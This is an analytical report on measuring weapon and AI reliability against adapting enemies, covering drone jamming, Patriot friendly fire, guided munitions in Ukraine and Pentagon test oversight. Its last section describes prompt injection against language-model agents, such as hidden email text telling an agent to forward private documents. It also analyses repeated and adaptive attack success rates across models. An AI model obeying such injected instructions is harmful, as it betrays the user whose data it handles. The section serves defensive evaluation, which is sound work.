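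Suppose that on a hot day a drone fails in 12 of 40 flights under jamming and ten of 40 flights without it. Reporting only the 30% failure rate under jamming would be accurate but misleading, because the difference between the two rates is only five percentage points and could easily be chance. The main problem would then be heat or some other fault.

The comparison works only if the two groups of flights are otherwise alike. If the testers flew without jamming in the cool morning and with jamming in the hot afternoon, they could not tell whether jamming or heat caused a difference in the results. They should choose at random which flights to jam. If they suspect that heat makes the radio more vulnerable to jamming, they also need flights with and without jamming in both cool and hot conditions.

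Failures caused by the environment are also easier to forecast than failures caused by an enemy. A drone that overheats at 45 °C this summer will probably overheat at 45 °C next summer, and a better cooling system may solve the problem permanently. A failure rate measured under jamming holds only as long as the enemy uses similar jammers. If engineers make the drone resistant to those jammers, the enemy may try another frequency or switch to decoys.

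Some failures are caused by both the environment and the enemy. A drone with a weak radio may withstand heat or light jamming alone but fail under both, and an enemy can choose to attack when it is hot. Testers should record such a failure under both causes, because assigning it to only one would hide the combinations that an attacker is most likely to exploit.

### Why good test data are scarce

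Realistic trials take time and space. If a range completed ten a day, the 1,740 trials would take 174 working days, and each trial would need vehicles, targets, observers and an opposing team. Some would also destroy the weapon. Testers need permission to jam radio or satellite signals because aircraft and phones may use the same frequencies.

The enemy's methods are harder to obtain than a test range, because some are secret and others don't exist yet. The military may not want to imitate a foreign jammer on an open range, because the enemy could learn how much American intelligence has discovered. Testers then have to work in secure rooms with a small number of cleared people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that cuts to secure workspace had made it harder for the Pentagon's independent testers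 to oversee work involving classified information.

Software may also change before a long test ends. With monthly updates, a test lasting 174 working days would cover eight or nine versions, and each version would get at most about 200 trials, or three or four per combination. The directive requires testing of changes made after the first operational test. Repeating every trial after each update is impractical, so engineers must judge which earlier results still apply. A small change to a radio's software may not affect target recognition, but retraining the recognition program could affect all 60 combinations.

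Vendors may hold much of the information needed for such a judgement. Air Force officials told GAO that they had too little insight into the data, algorithms or characteristics of their suppliers' proprietary models, according to the website Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A buyer in this position can count failures on a test range, but it can't see whether the supplier trained the software on scenes like those in the test, or how an update changed it.

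The government has the most power to demand this information before it signs a contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from earlier purchases and apply them to later ones. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so contracts signed without access to test records could affect many systems.

Sharing test results between services is a sensible way to get more from scarce data. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to do this for counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If one service has cleared a configuration or test result, others facing the same threat must use it to speed up their approvals. A service must not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

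This could save weeks of duplicate trials, but it depends on what counts as "the same threat". Two bases may both face small drones, but one enemy may steer them by radio and the other through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. A jammer's perfect record against the radio-controlled drones would be no evidence that it could stop the cable-controlled ones. Before reusing a result, the second base should check which drones and countermeasures the first test included.

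The memo also allows temporary approvals when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, and tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay. This is reasonable for a base already under attack, but the risk of delay would be a bad reason to stop testing once temporary approval is granted. The force should record failures and near misses during that period, because use against a real opponent will produce data that no test range could supply.

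### Cuts to the independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has checked the services' weapons tests for more than four decades. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves operational test plans for autonomous weapons in major programmes. It also judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards, including those on "potential adversary action". Its review matters because the service that buys a weapon also wants to field it, and may be tempted to accept an easy test.

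On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its workforce and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. Its remaining action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

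These officers have an interest in keeping their office large, so their warning alone would be weak evidence. But GAO itself concluded that the cuts had reduced the depth and breadth of oversight, though it also found that the reorganisation had simplified some processes. It found that a halt in work on a support contract had disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

None of this shows how many defective weapons the remaining staff have missed. Investigators may learn of a missed defect only when the weapon fails in use. If the number of reported problems falls after the cuts, the weapons may have improved, or fewer people may be looking for problems. Analysts could tell which only if they knew how closely the office had examined each programme.

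Oversight is even thinner for weapons on the "middle tier" path, which lets the services field equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the test office's list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on these efforts. The services run their own tests, so the other 95 or so may still have been tested well. But action officers worried that services might choose the faster path to avoid some operational and live-fire testing.

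Not every middle-tier project is an autonomous weapon, so these numbers do not show what share of autonomous weapons go without independent scrutiny. The Pentagon could publish that share without revealing how any weapon works. DefenseScoop reports that the department has said little even about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

### Ten projects in the GAO report of October 2026

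A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), is about the Pentagon's use of AI more broadly. It covers ten projects, one from each of ten military organisations, with uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so the ten are less than 3% of the total. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO warned that its survey results cannot be generalised to the rest.

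GAO asked each project about "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. Six of the ten officials who answered had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the programme's tenets, which include testing and monitoring. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

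A team that looks hard for problems should find some, so the six who found risks do not necessarily run the worst projects. The other four may have safer systems or may not have looked. The reported answers describe how teams manage their projects, not failures, trials or attack success rates, so they cannot show whether any of the ten systems would work against an enemy.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whom Directive 3000.09 makes responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. Officials told GAO that the division's task included building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring.

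By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that during this time they had problems more cooperation could have helped with. The Marine Corps reported that tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified networks, according to Bot Mutiny. This is a serious problem for weapons because information about enemy countermeasures is often classified.

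Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument if an enemy will field similar weapons first, but assessing it requires an estimate of how often the American weapons would fail. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. His view is persuasive for testing in particular, because a drone that a cheap decoy can fool is of little use, however quickly it is fielded.

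The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. For weapons that face adaptive enemies, it may matter more that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, a force could keep relying on a successful test long after the enemy had found a countermeasure that the testers never tried.

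## Combat records of Patriot missiles and of drones in Ukraine

A weapon's combat record should be the best evidence of how it performs against an adversary, because no test team can fully imitate real opponents. But armies keep these records in the middle of a war, see only some of the results and publish very little. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, which is a failure rate of 18% or one in 20,500, depending on what is counted as an opportunity for failure. In Ukraine, an American guided shell lost so much accuracy, probably because of Russian jamming, that by August 2023 its hit rate from January was useless as a forecast.

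### The aircraft that Patriot shot down

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its maker, Raytheon, describes it as having "automated operations" that a person can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In the 2003 war, its assigned task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

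Late on 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired. Both airmen died. On 2 April, Patriot software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An operator fired two missiles at it, according to the AI Incident Database, and the pilot died.

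The software classified the aircraft and the crew decided to fire, so both contributed to these failures, though the crew's role was small by design. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had to question the software's classification of the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives about a minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. A minute might be long enough to ask headquarters about an unidentified aircraft, but this crew could reach its headquarters only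 through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

### One cause or eight

US Central Command concluded that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder, which answers identification queries, had failed. It found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

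The British board of inquiry also blamed the transponder, which had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. But it listed seven other contributory factors. Programmers had based the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on many kinds from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited.

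Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that this incident had no single cause. A database with only one column for the cause could accurately list it as a transponder failure, and a buyer might conclude that nothing was wrong with Patriot.

Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that investigators attributed the shooting of the F/A-18 to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley traces both cases to earlier problems. Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 also helped cause these failures with aircraft, by encouraging units to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government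 Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at following aircraft.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, disagrees about the remedy. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction, which it attributes to a disconnect between Army users and the software contractors. The ignored test results fit both explanations, because they should have reached the contractors as well as the crews.

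### The denominator for friendly fire

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 Iraq war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a CBS television investigation, gives three friendly targets in 12 uses, or 25%. The third may be an incident in which an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. If so, it doesn't belong in a count of Patriot's attacks.

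The Defense Science Board gives figures for other kinds of exposure. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during 30 days of war, and about 60 American and allied Patriot batteries were in the region. The same two losses then produce very different rates:

| Exposure | Amount | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American batteries | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Days in the field, summed over 60 batteries | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
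| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Chances to observe a friendly flight, if every battery saw every flight once | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

Another possible denominator is the number of missiles fired, but Central Command had not announced the total when Arms Control Today asked in April 2003 for its article *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. This measure would also make the record look better if crews fired more interceptors at each enemy missile. The crews fired two missiles at the F/A-18 and apparently one at the Tornado. If they fired two at each of the nine Iraqi missiles, 3 of 21 missiles, or 14%, were fired at friendly aircraft. If they fired four at each, the share was 8%.

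The share of engagements that were friendly fire has a similar defect, because it depends on how much the enemy attacks. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft, that share would have fallen from 18% to 2%, without making any pilot safer. The rate per flight within range of a battery is much more useful to a pilot. If only a tenth of the 41,000 flights came within range, that rate was one aircraft shot down per 2,050 flights.

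All these rates are imprecise because they are based on two events. For engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 52%. For flights, it runs from one in 169,000 to one in 5,700, if the two shootings were independent. They may not have been, because both batteries used the same kind of software and their crews had similar training.

The task is also very hard because friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. To keep friendly fire below 1% of engagements, Patriot and its crews could mistakenly engage only one in about 450,000 friendly flights, an error rate 22 times lower than their actual rate. At the same error rate, friendly fire would make up a larger share of engagements if the enemy fired less often.

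### Nine intercepts out of nine, 18 or 23

There is also a dispute about which missiles to count when calculating Patriot's success rate in the same war. The Army claimed that Patriot destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), calculated Patriot's interception rate from the 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's report. She excluded one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of range. Patriot had intercepted nine of the remaining 18, which is 50% of those and 39% of all 23.

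Samson's 50% is probably too low. Patriot crews do not need to shoot at a missile that will land in empty desert, and Central Command said in April that they had let six go for this reason. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area it was defending. But the Army's 100% leaves out any missile that crews should have engaged but did not. To settle the matter, an analyst would need each missile's predicted impact point and the reason for each decision not to fire.

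Even nine successes in nine attempts support a reliability of only at least 72% with 95% confidence, by the method used earlier for test firings. The record also combines two kinds of interceptor. The Arms Control Association credits the newest, the PAC-3, with two of the nine kills, and two successes in two attempts support only 22%. The targets were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, so the record is weak evidence of how Patriot would perform against faster missiles or ones that release decoys.

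Recent totals are larger but no easier to interpret. An American general said that Army air defences had successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, and had "neutralized" over 1,200 missiles and drones in Operation Epic Fury, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles and Drones in Epic Fury*. Both figures count only successes and combine Patriot with other systems. In Epic Fury, 1,200 successes would mean a rate of 96% if the defenders had tried to stop 1,250 targets, but 40% if they had tried to stop 3,000.

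### Excalibur shells and the expiry of evidence

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself towards coordinates that gunners enter before firing. It tracks its movement with inertial sensors and corrects their readings using GPS. People choose the target and the shell cannot pick another, so it is guided rather than autonomous. Its record is still relevant to autonomous weapons that navigate by satellite, because an enemy can jam their signals in the same way.

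Ukraine's military studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to New York Times figures relayed by the Kyiv Post. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal describes a similar fall, from over 50% to under 10% within several months. Both newspapers relied on confidential Ukrainian assessments, so outsiders cannot check the counts. The New York Times reporters saw only one of two assessments, according to their report as carried by The Japan Times (2024).

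A faster decline appears in testimony to the US Congress. Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, put the fall at 70% to 6% in six weeks, and credited his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence research institute. The slower version is better supported because it comes with dates, places and an approximate number of shells. If a hit rate falls by a constant proportion in each period, its half-life is

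half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(p₀ / p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the hit rates at the beginning and end of time t. The fall from 55% to 6% in seven months gives a half-life of about 2.2 months. Patt's figures give 12 days. The two accounts thus disagree by a factor of more than five about how quickly the evidence expired, although both end at 6%.

The reported costs don't quite fit the hit rates either. The cost per successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, and in the worst case only one shell in 19 hit, which implies a price of $100,000 per shell. At that price, $300,000 per success means that one shell in three hit at the start, not 55%. A successful strike might have needed more than one hit, or the figures might cover different periods, but the initial hit rate is less certain than the 55% figure suggests.

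Ukrainian observers confirmed hits by watching where shells landed. According to the assessment, the final rate is unclear because gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and many landed unobserved. The Kyiv Post reports that nobody has stated how close a shell had to land to count as a hit.

Jamming is the most likely explanation for most of the decline, but some misses may have had other causes. Troops could have supplied the wrong coordinates or target height, or skipped some of the slow programming that the shell requires. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, and the reason is unclear. Some of them do not use GPS, so GPS jamming should not have reduced their accuracy.

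An average over the whole period would have concealed the fall. If an army fires 1,000 shells in January with 55% hits and 200 in August with 6%, the combined hit rate is 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of less than three percentage points either side. But a gunner in September should expect something close to 6%. A larger January sample would narrow the interval but move the average further from that rate.

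### Patches, new countermeasures and other launchers

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, lost accuracy in Ukraine and regained some of it. Ukraine first used it in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. In May the manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to Russian countermeasures. Russia then increased those countermeasures, and hit rates fell to their lowest point in July, although they were above 60% for much of the year. Results from testing the new version in May would have been accurate then but misleading by the summer.

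The US Air Force states that without GPS, half of JDAM bombs should land within 30 metres of the target if the aircraft has given them good position data. The Kyiv Post doubts whether Ukraine's MiG-29 and Su-27 jets could provide the same data as Western aircraft. A miss of three-quarters of a mile suggests a problem beyond the loss of GPS, perhaps false signals or poor data from the aircraft.

The GBU-39, a small guided bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time when Ukrainian aircraft dropped it. Its ground-launched version was ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, blamed jamming and tactical and logistical problems for the failure of a weapon that experts identified as this version. The bomb's record from aircraft therefore did not carry over to a ground launcher, even against the same enemy. That record was also only a few months old, and Ukrainian officials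 expected weapons that were effective then to become less effective within a year.

Ukrainian forces sometimes destroyed Russian jammers with drones before firing HIMARS rockets. If the rockets then hit more often, the improvement came from using drones and rockets together, and another force that fires the rockets without first destroying enemy jammers should expect worse results.

### Drones that guide themselves at the end

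An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching video sent over a radio link. Jamming can break the link as the drone approaches its target. With automated terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. This should help against jamming, but not if the drone loses its link before the operator has found a target. Smoke or a decoy could still defeat the software.

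Patt reports that Ukrainian units that could reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", while units that had to wait for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20%. He does not define efficiency, and the comparison concerns how quickly units can change software, not terminal guidance. Units with their own programmers may also have better pilots or more reconnaissance drones, which could explain some of the difference. The figures date from March 2024, and Patt estimates that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

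A hit rate for terminal guidance can mislead if it leaves out drones that never lock on. Suppose 100 drones without guidance take off, 40 reach the target area and 20 hit. Of 100 drones with guidance, 50 get close enough for the software to lock on, and 40 of those hit. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate after lock-on beside the 20% achieved without guidance, which would suggest that guidance quadruples the hit rate. When both rates are counted from take-off, guidance doubles the hit rate from 20% to 40%.

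Hits are also difficult to confirm. The drone's own video ends no later than impact, and jamming may cut it off well before then. A second drone can film the result, but the same jamming may keep it away. If the software locks on to a decoy or a friendly vehicle after the link fails, the operator may never find out.

### What goes missing from combat data

Lost drones are the most obvious gap in the records. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones and loses contact with 600. Video from the other 400 confirms 240 hits, a rate of 60% among drones with a known result. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if every lost drone missed, to 84%, if every one hit, which is just possible with terminal guidance. More launches would not narrow this range unless the unit also learned what happened to a larger share of the lost drones.

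Two equally accurate weapons can have different hit rates because operators choose different targets for them. Suppose two types of drone both hit 80% of parked vehicles and 20% of moving ones. Operators send the first type against parked vehicles nine times out of ten, and the second against moving vehicles nine times out of ten. The first will have a hit rate of 74% and the second 26%. Operators have good reason to pick easy targets when each drone is expensive, but an analyst who does not know what they aimed at will attribute the higher hit rate to the drone itself.

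Troops also stop using weapons that disappoint them. LaPlante said that people fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times and "then they just throw it aside". A weapon that works half the time would fail on all three tries for one unit in eight, on average. Those units would abandon it with a 0% success rate, while luckier units would keep using it and report successes.

Publicity distorts the record in both directions. The US Army publicised Patriot's perfect record in Iraq, whereas RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* relied on leaked American documents for evidence that Russian jamming might be making JDAM bombs miss. Ukrainian officials had a reason to emphasise failures, because they discussed their confidential assessments with The Washington Post in the hope of drawing attention to their military's needs. One senior official called HIMARS "completely ineffective" after the Russians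 began jamming it, although Kyiv still considered the rockets effective. Both assessments could be honest, because a 50-foot miss can ruin an attack on a narrow bridge but matters much less against a large depot.

### A log of every launch

A usable combat record includes every launch, even when the weapon disappears or the operator aborts it. For each launch, the unit should record the date, the software version, the intended target, any countermeasure it detected and how it confirmed the result. The record should allow several causes for each loss, as the British inquiry did for the Tornado, and an entry for "unknown". Even with wreckage, a flight recorder and witnesses from both countries, the Tornado investigators could name only the most likely reason the transponder sent no signal, and a drone unit will seldom have any of that evidence.

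The log of a defensive system like Patriot should include launches and also friendly aircraft that the software classified as hostile but the crew did not shoot at. If the software misclassified 20 friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights and crews held fire in 18 of those cases, it made ten times as many dangerous errors as there were shootings. Analysts could also use the log to tell whether crews were catching the software's errors or the software was making few.

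Dates and versions let analysts discard old evidence. A force can notice a collapse like Excalibur's after few launches. If a shell still hits 55% of the time, the chance of five or fewer hits in 20 shots is less than 1%, but if its hit rate has fallen to 6%, such a result is almost certain. A unit that observes ten shots a day could therefore detect the change in two days. Measuring the new hit rate takes longer. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, analysts need to observe 96 launches under the same countermeasure, or about seven a day if the enemy changes method every two weeks.

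Secrecy and slow investigations make the evidence even older by the time it is published. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, about nine times the half-life of Excalibur's hit rate. A hit rate that old would be nearly useless for predicting performance against an enemy who had kept adapting.

Evidence about a system's own faults can stay relevant for longer. In 2006, Hawley's team took part in an operational test of new Patriot software that the Army had developed to address many of the problems seen in Iraq. Friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to troops mostly left out the problems with crew performance and training that the test exposed.

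## Language models under repeated attack and in targeting tests

An artillery unit may need days to observe enough shots to tell that jamming has made its shells inaccurate. Developers of language-model agents can collect as many attempts in minutes. They can start 100 copies of an agent from the same state, attack each one, log every step and reset them all, and nobody gets hurt if an attack works. If each attempt takes a minute, 100 copies can complete 1,740 attempts in less than 20 minutes. A test range would need months for as many drone flights.

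Many of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can do this without access to the user's computer. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one message contains hidden text telling the agent to forward private documents. The user's request and the attacker's message both reach the agent as text, and the agent may follow the attacker's instructions.

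Attackers also benefit when attempts take little effort. They can practice on a publicly available model and then put one page where thousands of agents will read it.

### Attack success after repeated attempts

Testers usually prepare a set of scenarios, each with a task for the agent and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining a password. The attack success rate after k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, this rate is

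1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker succeeds in 9.6% of scenarios within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. Most attackers who can try 100 times would therefore succeed against an agent that resists 99% of single attacks.

Now suppose an agent fails on every attempt in 1% of scenarios and never fails in the other 99%. The success rate for a single attack is again 1%, but 100 attempts per scenario still break the agent in only 1% of scenarios. The single-attempt rate alone therefore can't distinguish the two agents. Repeated attacks are much less likely to break the second agent in a randomly chosen scenario, but an attacker who finds one of its weak scenarios can exploit it every time.

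Real agents probably fall in between. If each scenario i has its own probability pᵢ, the overall rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average probability, so the simple formula is a ceiling if the attacker does not learn from failed attempts. An attacker who does learn can exceed it. For example, if the chance of success is 1% for each of the first ten attempts and 5% for each of the next 90, the attacker succeeds at least once 99% of the time, compared with 63% if the chance stays at 1%.

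### Measured rates for Claude and its competitors

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an Anthropic model from November 2025, on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

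For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports results from up to 200 attempts on an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer results, for up to 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark called IPI. The last column below gives the rate that the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate:

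| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

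In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than independence predicts, and the gap is largest for long series. Attackers took 200 attempts to reach 79% on Opus 4.6, but would have needed only eight if the attempts had been independent. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and most of the easy ones are broken early. With Opus 4.5, the first attempt broke 4.7% of scenarios, while attempts 11 to 100 each broke an average of about 0.65% of those that remained.

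This is partly good news for defenders. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded in most scenarios after 100 attempts, which a buyer could not have known from the single-attempt success rate of 4.7%. A buyer who used the formula would have seen the danger but overestimated it.

Accounts of the Opus 4.5 results disagree about which setting was attacked. VentureBeat assigns the same three percentages to coding and reports a rate of 0% for computer use. For Opus 4.6, it reports the reverse pattern, with 0% in coding over 200 attempts and 78.6% in computer use. It is more likely that VentureBeat attached the Opus 4.5 percentages to the wrong test than that two successive models had exactly opposite weaknesses. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one section for the Gray Swan benchmark and another for adaptive attackers in settings such as coding, so the two are easy to confuse.

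On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, all Anthropic models. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, close to the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Gray Swan's involvement makes the comparison more credible than one Anthropic designed alone. But Anthropic published it in the system card for Opus 5, which had the best result, and a developer has little reason to publish a comparison that its new model loses.

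These figures do not show how much models have improved since 2025, because Anthropic had introduced a new prompt-injection benchmark by the time it released Sonnet 5. The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is more reliable because both faced the same test.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

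Testing an agent against a fixed list of attacks usually makes it look more robust than it is. Suppose five of the 1,000 attacks on a list succeed, a rate of 0.5%. The developer trains the agent to resist those five, and the success rate falls to zero. An attacker who slightly changes the five may still succeed as often as before. The defended version of the Go program KataGo was similarly vulnerable once its attacker had trained against it.

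Gray Swan also has a tool called Shade that carries out adaptive attacks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 relied on campaigns of 200 attempts that used reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for success and adjusts its later attempts. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against a coding agent, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. Professional attackers also tried to hijack a browser agent in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, and succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards.

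The same model had an attack success rate of 0.5% on the IPI benchmark, so the adaptive attackers' success rates were about 14 times higher in coding and 60 times higher in the browser. Adaptation explains only part of this difference. A browser agent reads pages that strangers wrote, and a coding agent may have fewer ways to do what the attacker wants. To isolate the effect of adaptation, testers would have to change the attacker while keeping the agent, scenarios and safeguards the same.

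The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and budget. If a new model does better than an old one, it may be more robust, or its attackers may have been weaker. A fixed list gives every model the same attacks, so it can rank models fairly even when it understates how often each would fail. The ranking is no longer fair if only one developer has trained its model on the list.

Safeguards can also appear more effective against a single attempt than against many repeated attempts. They stopped 70% of the single attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against the Opus 4.8 coding agent. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of 27%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but an attacker who keeps trying has more chances to find what a safeguard misses.

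Opus 5 has the best reported browser result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the formula RAND used for test miles, this result rules out only breach rates above 2.3% at 95% confidence, and only for similar scenarios and equally capable attackers. If the attackers reused methods they had developed against Opus 4.8, Opus 5 faced a fixed list of attacks, and a new campaign against it would be stronger evidence. The fall from 31% to zero is also hard to interpret, because the 31% was measured without safeguards and the zero may have been measured with them.

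According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that in an earlier test, an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, which Anthropic treated as a meaningful risk.

### From a success rate to a rate of harm

The rate of harm also depends on how often an agent encounters attacks. Suppose two companies each give the same agent a million tasks, and 2% of attacks on it succeed. At the first company, the agent reads only internal documents and encounters one attack per million tasks. At the second, it reads public web pages and encounters one attack per 1,000 tasks. The first company should expect 0.02 successful attacks, and the second 20.

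An attack's success rate also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A company that quoted only the chat result would understate the risk for systems that use tools or read outside content.

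Successful attacks also differ in how much damage they do. An agent that can only read a calendar may reveal an appointment, but one with access to a company's payments may lose the company money.

These results go out of date because developers can update a model as quickly as attackers can change their methods. Anthropic tested prompt injection again for Mythos 5.1 less than two months after the Opus 5 results. A buyer can use such tests to choose between models under one threat model. To estimate losses, the buyer also needs deployment records, including the number of hostile instructions that agents read and ignored.

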